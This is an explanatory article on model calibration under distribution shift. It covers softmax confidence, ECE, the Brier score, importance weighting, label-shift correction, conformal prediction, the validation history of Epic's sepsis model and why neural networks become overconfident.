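# Distribution shift, training on a model's own outputs, and overconfidence

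## Confidence, calibration and the kinds of distribution shift

In machine learning, a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. An image classifier that outputs "cat, 0.93" has a confidence of 93%, and a language model can state the same figure in words. People and programs act on these numbers. A hospital may pass a scan to a doctor when the confidence is low, and an automated agent may go ahead without asking when it is high. This works only if the confidence matches how often the model is right.

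A model's confidence can stop matching its accuracy for two reasons. The model may be used on cases that differ from its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Or its training data may come from another model, whose mistakes and tendencies then pass into the new one. Discussions of both situations tend to conflate three problems: the model makes more mistakes, its outputs become less varied, and its confidence no longer matches its accuracy. Any of these can occur without the others, so each needs its own measure.

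### From scores to probabilities

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every answer it could give. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score z and dividing by the sum:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier predicts "cat", and its confidence is the largest probability, 67%.

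A language model does the same with many more options. At each step it scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities of each token coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers have very low probabilities, and researchers often correct for length before comparing answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) also considers two other signals of confidence, which are the confidence a model states in words ("I am 80% sure") and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model's token probabilities may be trustworthy when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so anyone who claims that a model is overconfident has to specify which signal they mean.

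Temperature is a single positive number T that divides all the scores before softmax. With T = 2, the model's confidence in "cat" falls from 67% to 51%, and with T = 0.5 it rises to 87%. "Cat" stays on top each time because dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the scores. Temperature therefore changes the confidence of every answer without affecting accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the scores has this property.

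Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

In the example, the entropy is 0.64 bits at T = 0.5, 1.20 at T = 1 and 1.47 at T = 2. The maximum is 1.58, when all three answers are equally likely. Raising the temperature never lowers a classifier's entropy, but it can lower the entropy of whole texts, as Mattei and Loureiro found with a toy model that writes two tokens. The model's two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. After the slightly likelier one, the second token is close to a coin-flip, while after the other it is nearly certain. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the likelier first token more often, so over some range of temperatures the text as a whole becomes less predictable. Whether this matters in full-size language models is still open, but it is a reason not to assume that a higher temperature always makes text more diverse.

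### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are right:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Overconfidence is the signed difference over a whole set of answers,

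overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy,

and a negative result means underconfidence.

An average of this kind can hide errors that cancel. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 95% and half at 55%, and is right 75% of the time in both halves. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so overconfidence is zero, yet every single figure is off by 20 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. It sorts n answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each bin Bₘ:

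ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Because ECE uses absolute values, it measures the size of the calibration error but not its direction. It also varies somewhat with the choice of bins. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, shows the direction. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

Calibration alone does not make confidence very useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can predict a 30% chance of rain every day and be perfectly calibrated without using any information about the particular day. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

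The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, reflects both qualities. With yᵢ = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is the mean squared error of the confidence, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (confidenceᵢ − yᵢ)²

Take two models that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 70 right answers | 70% | 99% |
| Confidence on the 30 wrong answers | 70% | 90% |
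| Overconfidence | 0 points | 26.3 points |
| ECE | 0 points | 27.7 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.243 |

Model A is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Model B ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so discarding answers below 95% confidence leaves only right ones. It is still miscalibrated, because the answers it gives with 90% confidence are all wrong.

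*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) decomposes the Brier score into the variance of the outcomes, minus the part of that variance that the confidence explains (its sharpness), plus a penalty for miscalibration. This gives 0.21 − 0 + 0 = 0.21 for Model A and 0.21 − 0.21 + 0.243 = 0.243 for Model B.

Someone with labelled examples can map Model B's confidence figures onto calibrated ones, because those figures already help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Model A's figures lack that information, and remapping them cannot add it. The most common correction, temperature scaling, chooses the temperature T that best fits labelled examples held back from training. Guo and colleagues assumed that those examples and the later test cases come from the same distribution, and the method can fail when they do not.

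### Which part of the distribution changes

Let x be an input and y its correct answer. A joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair, and it factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Distribution shift means that p(x, y) differs between the training data and the data the model is used on. Researchers usually classify shifts by which factor of p(x, y) changed.

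In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same, so the inputs are different but the correct answer for any given input doesn't change. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and is then given cartoons, in which a cat should still be labeled a cat.

In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on mail that was half spam and then used on an inbox that is 10% spam. Spam messages look the same as before but are less common. Suppose the filter was calibrated in training and gives a message an 80% probability of being spam, or odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds of spam have dropped from even to 1 to 9, so by Bayes' rule the correct odds are now 4 to 9, or a probability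 of 31%. A message the filter calls legitimate with 80% confidence is legitimate with odds of 36 to 1, or a probability of 97%. The filter is now badly overconfident when it predicts spam and underconfident when it predicts legitimate mail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) works through a case in which the model's probabilities are too low after the shift, with positive cases at 35% of the data. ECE rises from 0.01 to 0.15 while accuracy drops only modestly.

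Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), and the strict definition also requires p(x) to stay the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, so the same picture of a can has different correct labels in different regions. A fixed model's output depends only on the input, so if the inputs have not changed, its confidence has not changed either, and any drop in accuracy adds the same amount to the gap between confidence and accuracy. Inspecting the inputs cannot reveal the shift. In the book's extreme case, all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats", but the data look the same as before until somebody supplies new labels.

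The literature uses these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the competing usages and found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in p(y | x), which most others hold fixed. They called label shift "prior probability shift". They also noted that both factors can change at once, and considered such cases so hard that they were impossible to solve.

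A shift need not do harm, either, since inputs can move into a region where the model is just as accurate. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, object to monitors that only compare new inputs with old ones, because such monitors raise alarms over benign changes.

### When accuracy falls faster than confidence

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with a mean confidence of 90%, and 900 are right, so its overconfidence is zero. Then the cases change. On the next 1,000, its mean confidence is 86%, but 650 are right.

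The model's confidence fell by 4 points, to 86%, while its accuracy fell by 25 points, to 65%. An operator who watches only confidence would see a small drop that looks like a sensible response to harder material. The model is now overconfident by 86 − 65 = 21 points. A calibrated model with 86% confidence would make about 140 errors in 1,000 answers, but this one made 350. ECE must also be at least 21 points, because the average of the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy can't be smaller than the overall gap.

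The rule is simple bookkeeping:

change in overconfidence = change in confidence − change in accuracy

A calibrated model becomes overconfident whenever its accuracy falls faster than its confidence, even if its confidence is also falling. It becomes underconfident when its confidence falls faster than its accuracy, or when its accuracy rises faster than its confidence.

Real measurements come close to the invented case. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained image classifiers to recognise 25 broad categories, such as dog and fungus, from 383 subtypes, and tested them on 3,872 other subtypes of the same categories. A classifier should still label an unfamiliar breed of dog as "dog". For ResNet-50, a standard image network, accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones. Mean confidence fell less, from 93.4% to 82.3%, and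 ECE rose from 2.5 points to 21.7.

How far confidence lags behind a drop in accuracy depends on the kind of shift. Su and colleagues found that confidence fell by an average of 10.8 points on new subtypes, but by 18.6 points on familiar images degraded enough to lower accuracy by the same amount. AUROC, a measure of discrimination, also fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on the new subtypes in most of their datasets. Rescaling confidence cannot reverse that loss if it keeps the answers in the same order.

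The rule also covers changes in difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven language models from 2024 and 2025, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. One of their tests, LifeEval, varies the difficulty but keeps the type of question the same. The model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and an age they have already reached, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the 1-year margin, where the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%. They were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest because their confidence changed less with difficulty than their accuracy did.

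How far confidence lags behind difficulty varies between language models. Michael and colleagues regressed overconfidence on difficulty. A slope near 1 means roughly that confidence stays the same as the questions get harder. The slope averaged 0.73 for six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

### When a model supplies the training data

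Synthetic data are training data that a model produced. In self-training, a model learns from answers or labels it produced. In recursive training, each model in a sequence learns partly or wholly from the output of earlier ones. Each step in the sequence is called a generation.

Loops like these are also a case of distribution shift, except that the training data change while the world may stay the same. If p is the distribution of real cases and q is the distribution of a model's output, the next model learns from q but people use it on p, so any difference between the two is a shift by definition. If the first model only labelled real inputs, p(x) is intact but the model's answers replace p(y | x), which makes this a concept shift. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a successor that reproduces every label, including the 100 errors, gets a perfect score on the new training set. If the model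 also generated the inputs, both p(x) and p(y | x) can change, and rare kinds of input may go missing.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that a miscalibrated generator produces confident errors, which then become training data for the next round. They make this argument in a position paper and do not measure the effect. Over several generations, the damage can build up into model collapse.

The mismatch is older than generative models. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game's rendering engine. The detector did very well on other images from the engine but failed in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned to detect that texture.

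## Statistical corrections for shift and their limits, 2000 onwards

Under covariate shift the right answer for each input stays the same, so the old training data are still correct. They only mix the cases in the wrong proportions. That suggests a simple repair, which is to count the training cases that are common in deployment more heavily and the others less. Shimodaira worked out the theory in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Each training case gets the weight

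w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

If a kind of input makes up 10% of the training data and 30% of deployment, each such case has a weight of 3. Researchers call this importance weighting. It works because p_train cancels:

Σₓ p_train(x) · w(x) · loss(x) = Σₓ p_deploy(x) · loss(x)

Here loss(x) is the average error on input x, by the developer's chosen measure. The developer can estimate the left side from labelled training cases, and the right side is the average loss in deployment. The same substitution works for accuracy, the Brier score and choosing a temperature. In principle, a developer can therefore recalibrate a model for new conditions without collecting new labels.

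The equation holds only if p(y | x) is the same in training and deployment, because otherwise loss(x) differs between the two sides. Every kind of deployment input must also occur in training, or its weight would have a zero denominator. Applying the equation also requires knowing the weights.

Weighting training examples to match the deployment cases helps only some models. Shimodaira showed that with enough data these weights are the best choice when the model is too simple to express the true relation between inputs and answers. Equal weights are best when the model can express it. A straight line, for example, cannot follow a curve everywhere, so the weights make it fit well where the deployment cases lie. A model flexible enough to follow the whole curve doesn't need this adjustment, and unequal weights only make its estimates noisier.

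### What large weights cost

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 training cases come from a group that will make up half of deployment. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, and each of the other 990 gets 0.5 / 0.99, or about 0.505. The weights add up to 1,000, but half of that total now rests on ten cases. A standard formula, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe as a popular heuristic, converts this imbalance into an effective sample size:

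n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / 25,252 ≈ 40

The weighted estimate from the developer's 1,000 labelled cases is about as precise as an unweighted estimate from 40. If the model's accuracy is 80% in both groups, the standard error of the estimated accuracy rises from 1.3 percentage points to 6.4. A wrong label in the small group also distorts the estimate as much as 99 wrong labels in the large one.

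The weights in this example were known, but in practice a developer has to estimate them. The naive method estimates the two densities separately and uses their ratio as the weight. If it estimates the small group's share of training data as 0.5% when the true share is 1%, the group's weight doubles to 100. Such errors are hard to avoid with images and patient records, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the ratio is most sensitive to them where training data are scarce. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) call accurate estimation of the weights one of the key tasks in the field and propose estimating the ratio directly, without estimating the two densities.

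### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Label shift, where only the frequencies of the answers change, needs much less information: one number per answer is enough to correct the model.

Suppose a medical test detects 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence, 90 of the 100 sick patients test positive, and so do 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so a positive result is right 50% of the time. At 1% prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, there are 9 true positives and 99 false ones, so a positive result is right 9 times in 108, or 8.3% of the time. A doctor who still reads a positive result as a 50% chance of disease is overconfident by almost 42 percentage points.

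Bayes' rule corrects the figure, as it did for the spam filter:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The old odds after a positive result were 1 to 1. The prior odds fell by a factor of 11, from 1/9 to 1/99, so the new odds after a positive result are 1 to 11 and the probability is 1/12, again 8.3%. With more than two possible answers, the developer multiplies each probability by the ratio of that answer's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

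The new prevalence can even come from unlabelled data. If a fraction r of all patients test positive, then

prevalence = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 10.8% positive results, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.008 / 0.8 = 1%. But this estimate relies on the sensitivity and specificity staying the same at the new hospital. If the specificity there is 89% instead of 90%, 11.8% of patients test positive, and the formula gives a prevalence of 2.2%, more than twice the true figure.

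### A bound with a term nobody can check

Importance weighting and prior correction each assume that one part of the distribution stays fixed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what can be guaranteed without such an assumption. Let h be a classifier from some family, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, their bound is

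ε_deploy(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½ d + λ

The first term on the right, ε_train(h), is the classifier's error rate on new cases from the training distribution. An ordinary held-out test set measures it.

The second term measures how much training and deployment inputs differ in ways that affect this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate on training inputs and at some rate on deployment inputs. Half of d is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. Estimating d requires no labels, and in practice developers approximate it by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The more accurate that classifier is, the larger the estimated divergence.

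The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on the training distribution and error in deployment that any single classifier in the family achieves. When λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both distributions, so training on the old data cannot produce a good classifier for the new data.

Computing λ requires deployment labels, because λ depends on the error rate in deployment. In the previous section's example, where the labels for cats and dogs are swapped overnight, the pictures stay the same, so d is zero, and a perfect classifier has ε_train = 0. The swap reverses which answers are right, so any classifier's error rates before and after it add up to 1, and λ = 1. The bound correctly gives the deployment error of 100%, but all of it comes from λ, so someone without deployment labels would see only the two terms that are zero.

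The bound also limits overconfidence, because mean confidence in deployment can also be measured without labels. Suppose the test error is 5%, half of d is 20% and mean confidence is 90%. If λ is 3%, the deployment error is at most 28%, so accuracy is at least 72% and the model is overconfident by at most 18 points. If λ is 40%, the limit rises to 55 points, but the unlabelled data look the same in both cases.

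The sampling term shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows, but it can still be large enough on its own to make the guarantee uninformative. For a linear classifier on 999 features, with a million unlabelled examples from each distribution and 95% confidence, it adds 68 percentage points to the error bound. The theory is more useful for explaining what must hold for transfer to work than for calculating a bound.

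Ben-David and colleagues also analysed how a small labelled sample from deployment helps. They trained by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with weight α on deployment error and 1 − α on training error. This weighted error differs from the true deployment error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ), so a larger α reduces the contribution of λ, the term that nobody can check. It also makes the estimate noisier, because the labelled sample is small. In sentiment classification, intermediate values of α worked better than training on either source alone or weighting all examples equally.

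### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival. Epic Systems, whose software keeps the patient records of more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. It built the first version using more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

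Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019, during which the model had produced a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues judged both the model's discrimination and its calibration to be poor.

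The evaluations behind 0.63 and Epic's figures differed in what they measured as well as in their mix of patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and discarded scores from after clinicians had acted. Because the definition of y had changed, reweighting the patients could not have closed the gap. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition.

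In a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that the model would likely have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed. Epic also objected, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, that nobody had calibrated the model to Michigan's patients. The threshold affects the number of alerts and missed cases but not the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Local tuning could have raised the AUROC if it changed how the model combines its inputs, but not if it only rescaled the final scores.

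*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later analysis of 77,000 adults at the same health system, which kept the model and the definition of sepsis fixed and varied only which scores counted. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when scores from the whole hospital stay counted. That figure fell to 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model picked up clinicians' own suspicions, which appear in the record as tests and treatments. These signals predict sepsis well in old records but come too late to serve as a warning.

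Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work in February 2021, before the Michigan results appeared, and had switched to the international Sepsis-3 definition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the new model on its own past patients. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. This time the results were consistent with the developer's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

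The scores were still not comparable across sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. Between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. Staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find each case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours.

An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Because those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 criteria, the model's predictions can help create the labels that confirm them. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the switch, which is evidence against a large effect.

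Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals. Using the highest score per hospitalization, as most evaluations do, they found an AUROC of 0.86. When they tested hourly whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, and the share of alerts that were right fell from 14.5% to 4%. The usual method favours the model partly because it includes only the hours before onset for sepsis patients, which leaves out false alarms earlier in their stay.

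Their figures also allow a direct check of the label-shift assumption. Sepsis was ten times as common among patients over 69 as among those under 34.

| | Under 34 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Sensitivity | 35.2% | 67.1% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 67.8% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 22.9% | 13.7% |

If the groups differed only in prevalence, the model's sensitivity and specificity in the younger group would also hold in the older one, and about 77% of the older patients it flagged would have sepsis. The actual figure was 13.7%. Older patients without sepsis often show the same signs of illness as patients with it, so p(x | y) also differs between the groups. A hospital that corrected for prevalence alone would be far more overconfident than one that made no correction.

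In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether a model's own uncertainty can warn that patients are unlike those it was trained on. They trained networks to predict deaths in intensive care from two large sets of US records, leaving out certain groups, such as patients with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment. They then measured whether uncertainty was higher for those groups. The methods they tried, which included ensembles of networks and temperature scaling, could pick out only newborns, whose records differed most from the rest. In another test, they multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by up to 10,000, and most of the networks became more confident.

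The problem also occurs outside hospitals. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, includes tumour images from new hospitals, wildlife photographs from new camera sites and satellite images from later years. Models trained with standard methods did substantially worse on the new places and times than on familiar ones, and the existing methods for handling distribution shift did not close the gap.

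### Conformal prediction

Another approach, conformal prediction, outputs a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, rather than trying to make each probability correct. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the 1990s onwards.

1. Hold back 99 labelled cases on which the model did not train.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model did badly. For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability it gave the right answer.
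3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Call it q.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is q or less.

If q is 0.8, the set contains every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 20%. For the classifier that gave cat 67%, dog 24% and fox 9%, the set is cat and dog.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. Suppose the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Then the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90, which is exactly when the set contains the right answer. The argument works for any model, however badly calibrated. An overconfident model has larger scores on its mistakes, which can raise q and make the sets bigger.

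The 90% coverage is an average over all cases. Suppose one group makes up 90% of patients and another makes up 10%. If the sets contain the right answer for 95% of patients in the larger group and 45% in the smaller one, overall coverage is still 90%.

Distribution shift violates exchangeability. Tibshirani and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. With a target of 90%, coverage on unshifted test data averaged 90.2% over 5,000 random splits. They then resampled the test data to make certain inputs more common, without changing the relation between inputs and answers. Coverage fell to 82.2%, so the miss rate nearly doubled.

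Their remedy again uses importance weighting. It weights each old score in proportion to w(x), and q becomes the point below which 90% of the total weight lies. The new case also gets a weight, with its score set to infinity because its true score is unknown. Coverage rose to 90.8%, but it varied more from one split to the next because the effective sample size was smaller. The researchers knew the exact weights because they had created the shift, whereas users of deployed models don't know them. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that, outside such experiments, the method needs both a true covariate shift and weights that are exact or close to it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with the corresponding method for label shift.

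When the old data contain too little about a new case, the weighted method produces a useless set rather than a wrong one. For example, if only one of 100 held-back cases comes from a group that makes up half of deployment, that case has a weight of 50 and the other 99 together have 50. A new case from the same group adds another 50 at infinity, which is a third of the total weight. No finite q has 90% of the weight below it, so the set contains every possible answer.

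Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumptions about the shift altogether. Their method makes a series of predictions, learns the right answer after each one, and adjusts. Let α be the target miss rate, αₜ the miss rate the method currently aims for, and errₜ equal 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

With α = 0.1 and the step size γ = 0.005 that they used, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so αₜ settles only when the method misses one time in ten. If the data change so abruptly that every set misses, αₜ drops below zero after 23 misses, and the set then includes every possible outcome.

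They tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices. With a fixed αₜ, coverage for Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, fell during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed close to 90% over rolling two-year windows. They plotted four of the twelve stocks they tested, chosen because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version performed well on all twelve.

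The method's guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary picks. After T predictions, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With the values above and α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 181/T. The miss rate could be as high as 28% over 1,000 predictions, or about four years of trading days, and as high as 11.8% over 10,000. The bound applies to the long-run average and not to any particular day, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the original guarantee. Predicting every possible value nine times out of ten, and no value the tenth time, also achieves 90% coverage.

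The follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adds bounds for shorter periods. The corresponding 2021 bound required the user to know the size of the shift, and it assumed that the data came from a particular random process and that the model was never retrained. The newer bound needs none of this, although drawing conclusions about coverage from it still requires assuming that coverage changes smoothly with αₜ.

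Both methods need the correct label soon after each prediction. A trader learns yesterday's volatility today, but a hospital may have to wait days for a diagnosis. If treatment prevents the sepsis that a model predicted, the hospital never learns whether the patient would have developed it. Another approach, which Gibbs and Candès credit to Cauchois and colleagues, needs no new labels. The user instead has to guess the maximum distance between the training and test distributions, then enlarge the prediction sets enough to cover any shift within that distance.

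### Calibration under covariate shift in 2026

Most methods for correcting the calibration of predicted probabilities, rather than prediction sets, under covariate shift still rely on importance weights. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) proved that matching the whole input distribution is unnecessary. Calibration survives the shift exactly when, at every confidence level, the inputs given that confidence have the same average true probability of a correct answer before and after the shift.

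In one example, the inputs are numbers centred on −0.5 in training and on +0.5 in deployment. The model's confidence and the true probability both depend only on the distance from zero, so moving the inputs to the other side of zero does not change the model's calibration. The model is equally miscalibrated before and after the shift, since it is right only half the time when its confidence is 75%.

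They turned the condition into a training penalty. At each level of confidence, the penalty compares the average true probability among labelled training cases with that among unlabelled deployment cases. The true probabilities are unknown, so an extra output layer, trained on the training labels, estimates them. This avoids the huge weights, but it again requires accurate estimates for inputs unlike those the layer was trained on.

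The hardest digit-recognition test trains networks on handwritten digits and applies them to photographs of house numbers. Few handwritten digits resemble these photographs, so useful importance weights hardly exist. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, averaged over ten runs, for three image networks.

| | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | DenseNet40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 | 68.2 | 80.8 |
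| Temperature scaling | 61.3 | 68.1 | 77.2 |
| Importance weighting (TransCal) | 63.7 | 59.4 | 72.9 |
| New penalty | 21.5 | 36.8 | 38.4 |
| Calibration with deployment labels | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The new penalty removed between 46% and 65% of the error. Its advantage was smaller on easier shifts, and in one case an earlier method that builds artificial deployment data did slightly better. Dong and colleagues still assume that p(y | x) does not change, as do the methods they compare. Even with that assumption, their networks stayed miscalibrated by more than 20 points on the house numbers, while using labelled photographs reduced the error to 1 point or less.

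## Why neural networks stay confident on unfamiliar inputs, 2014 onwards

The networks that Dong and colleagues trained on handwritten digits misread most photographs of house numbers but were still highly confident. Researchers have studied errors like these since at least 2014, when Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated images that people could not recognise but image classifiers confidently labelled as familiar objects.

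Three mechanisms help explain why neural networks make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs. Training inflates confidence, even on familiar kinds of input. In many networks, confidence also keeps rising as inputs move further from the training data. And a feature that predicted an answer in training can keep raising that answer's score when it no longer predicts it.

### Training inflates the scores

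Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the loss on a training image of a cat is −ln 0.665, or 0.41. The network already scores cat highest, but doubling all three scores lowers the loss to 0.14, and multiplying them by five lowers it to 0.007. The loss never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it further by making the scores larger.

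Larger scores can increase the loss on new images. Suppose the network gives a new picture of a dog a score of 1 for "dog" and scores of 2 and 0 for the other two classes. The loss is 1.41. Doubling the scores raises it to 2.14, and multiplying them by five raises it to 5.01. The best scale for new images therefore depends on how often the network misclassifies them. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the training data contain no mistakes that would limit the size of the scores.

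Guo and colleagues observed the effect in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss on the same images rose because its probability estimates were getting worse.

On the same photographs, a five-layer network of a 1998 type had an ECE of 4.9 points, compared with 16.5 for a 110-layer one. Guo and colleagues found that ECE rose when they added layers, widened them or used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. ECE fell when they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept falling well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. That fits the explanation above, since large scores generally need large weights, but they did not claim to have established cause and effect.

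Newer models show the same pattern. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked a convolutional image network, a vision transformer and a language model during training or fine-tuning. In all three, expected calibration error (ECE) reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. The convolutional network was best calibrated after 60 of its 200 passes through the data. By the end of training, it was almost as confident about the images it had been unsure of at that point as it was about the easy ones.

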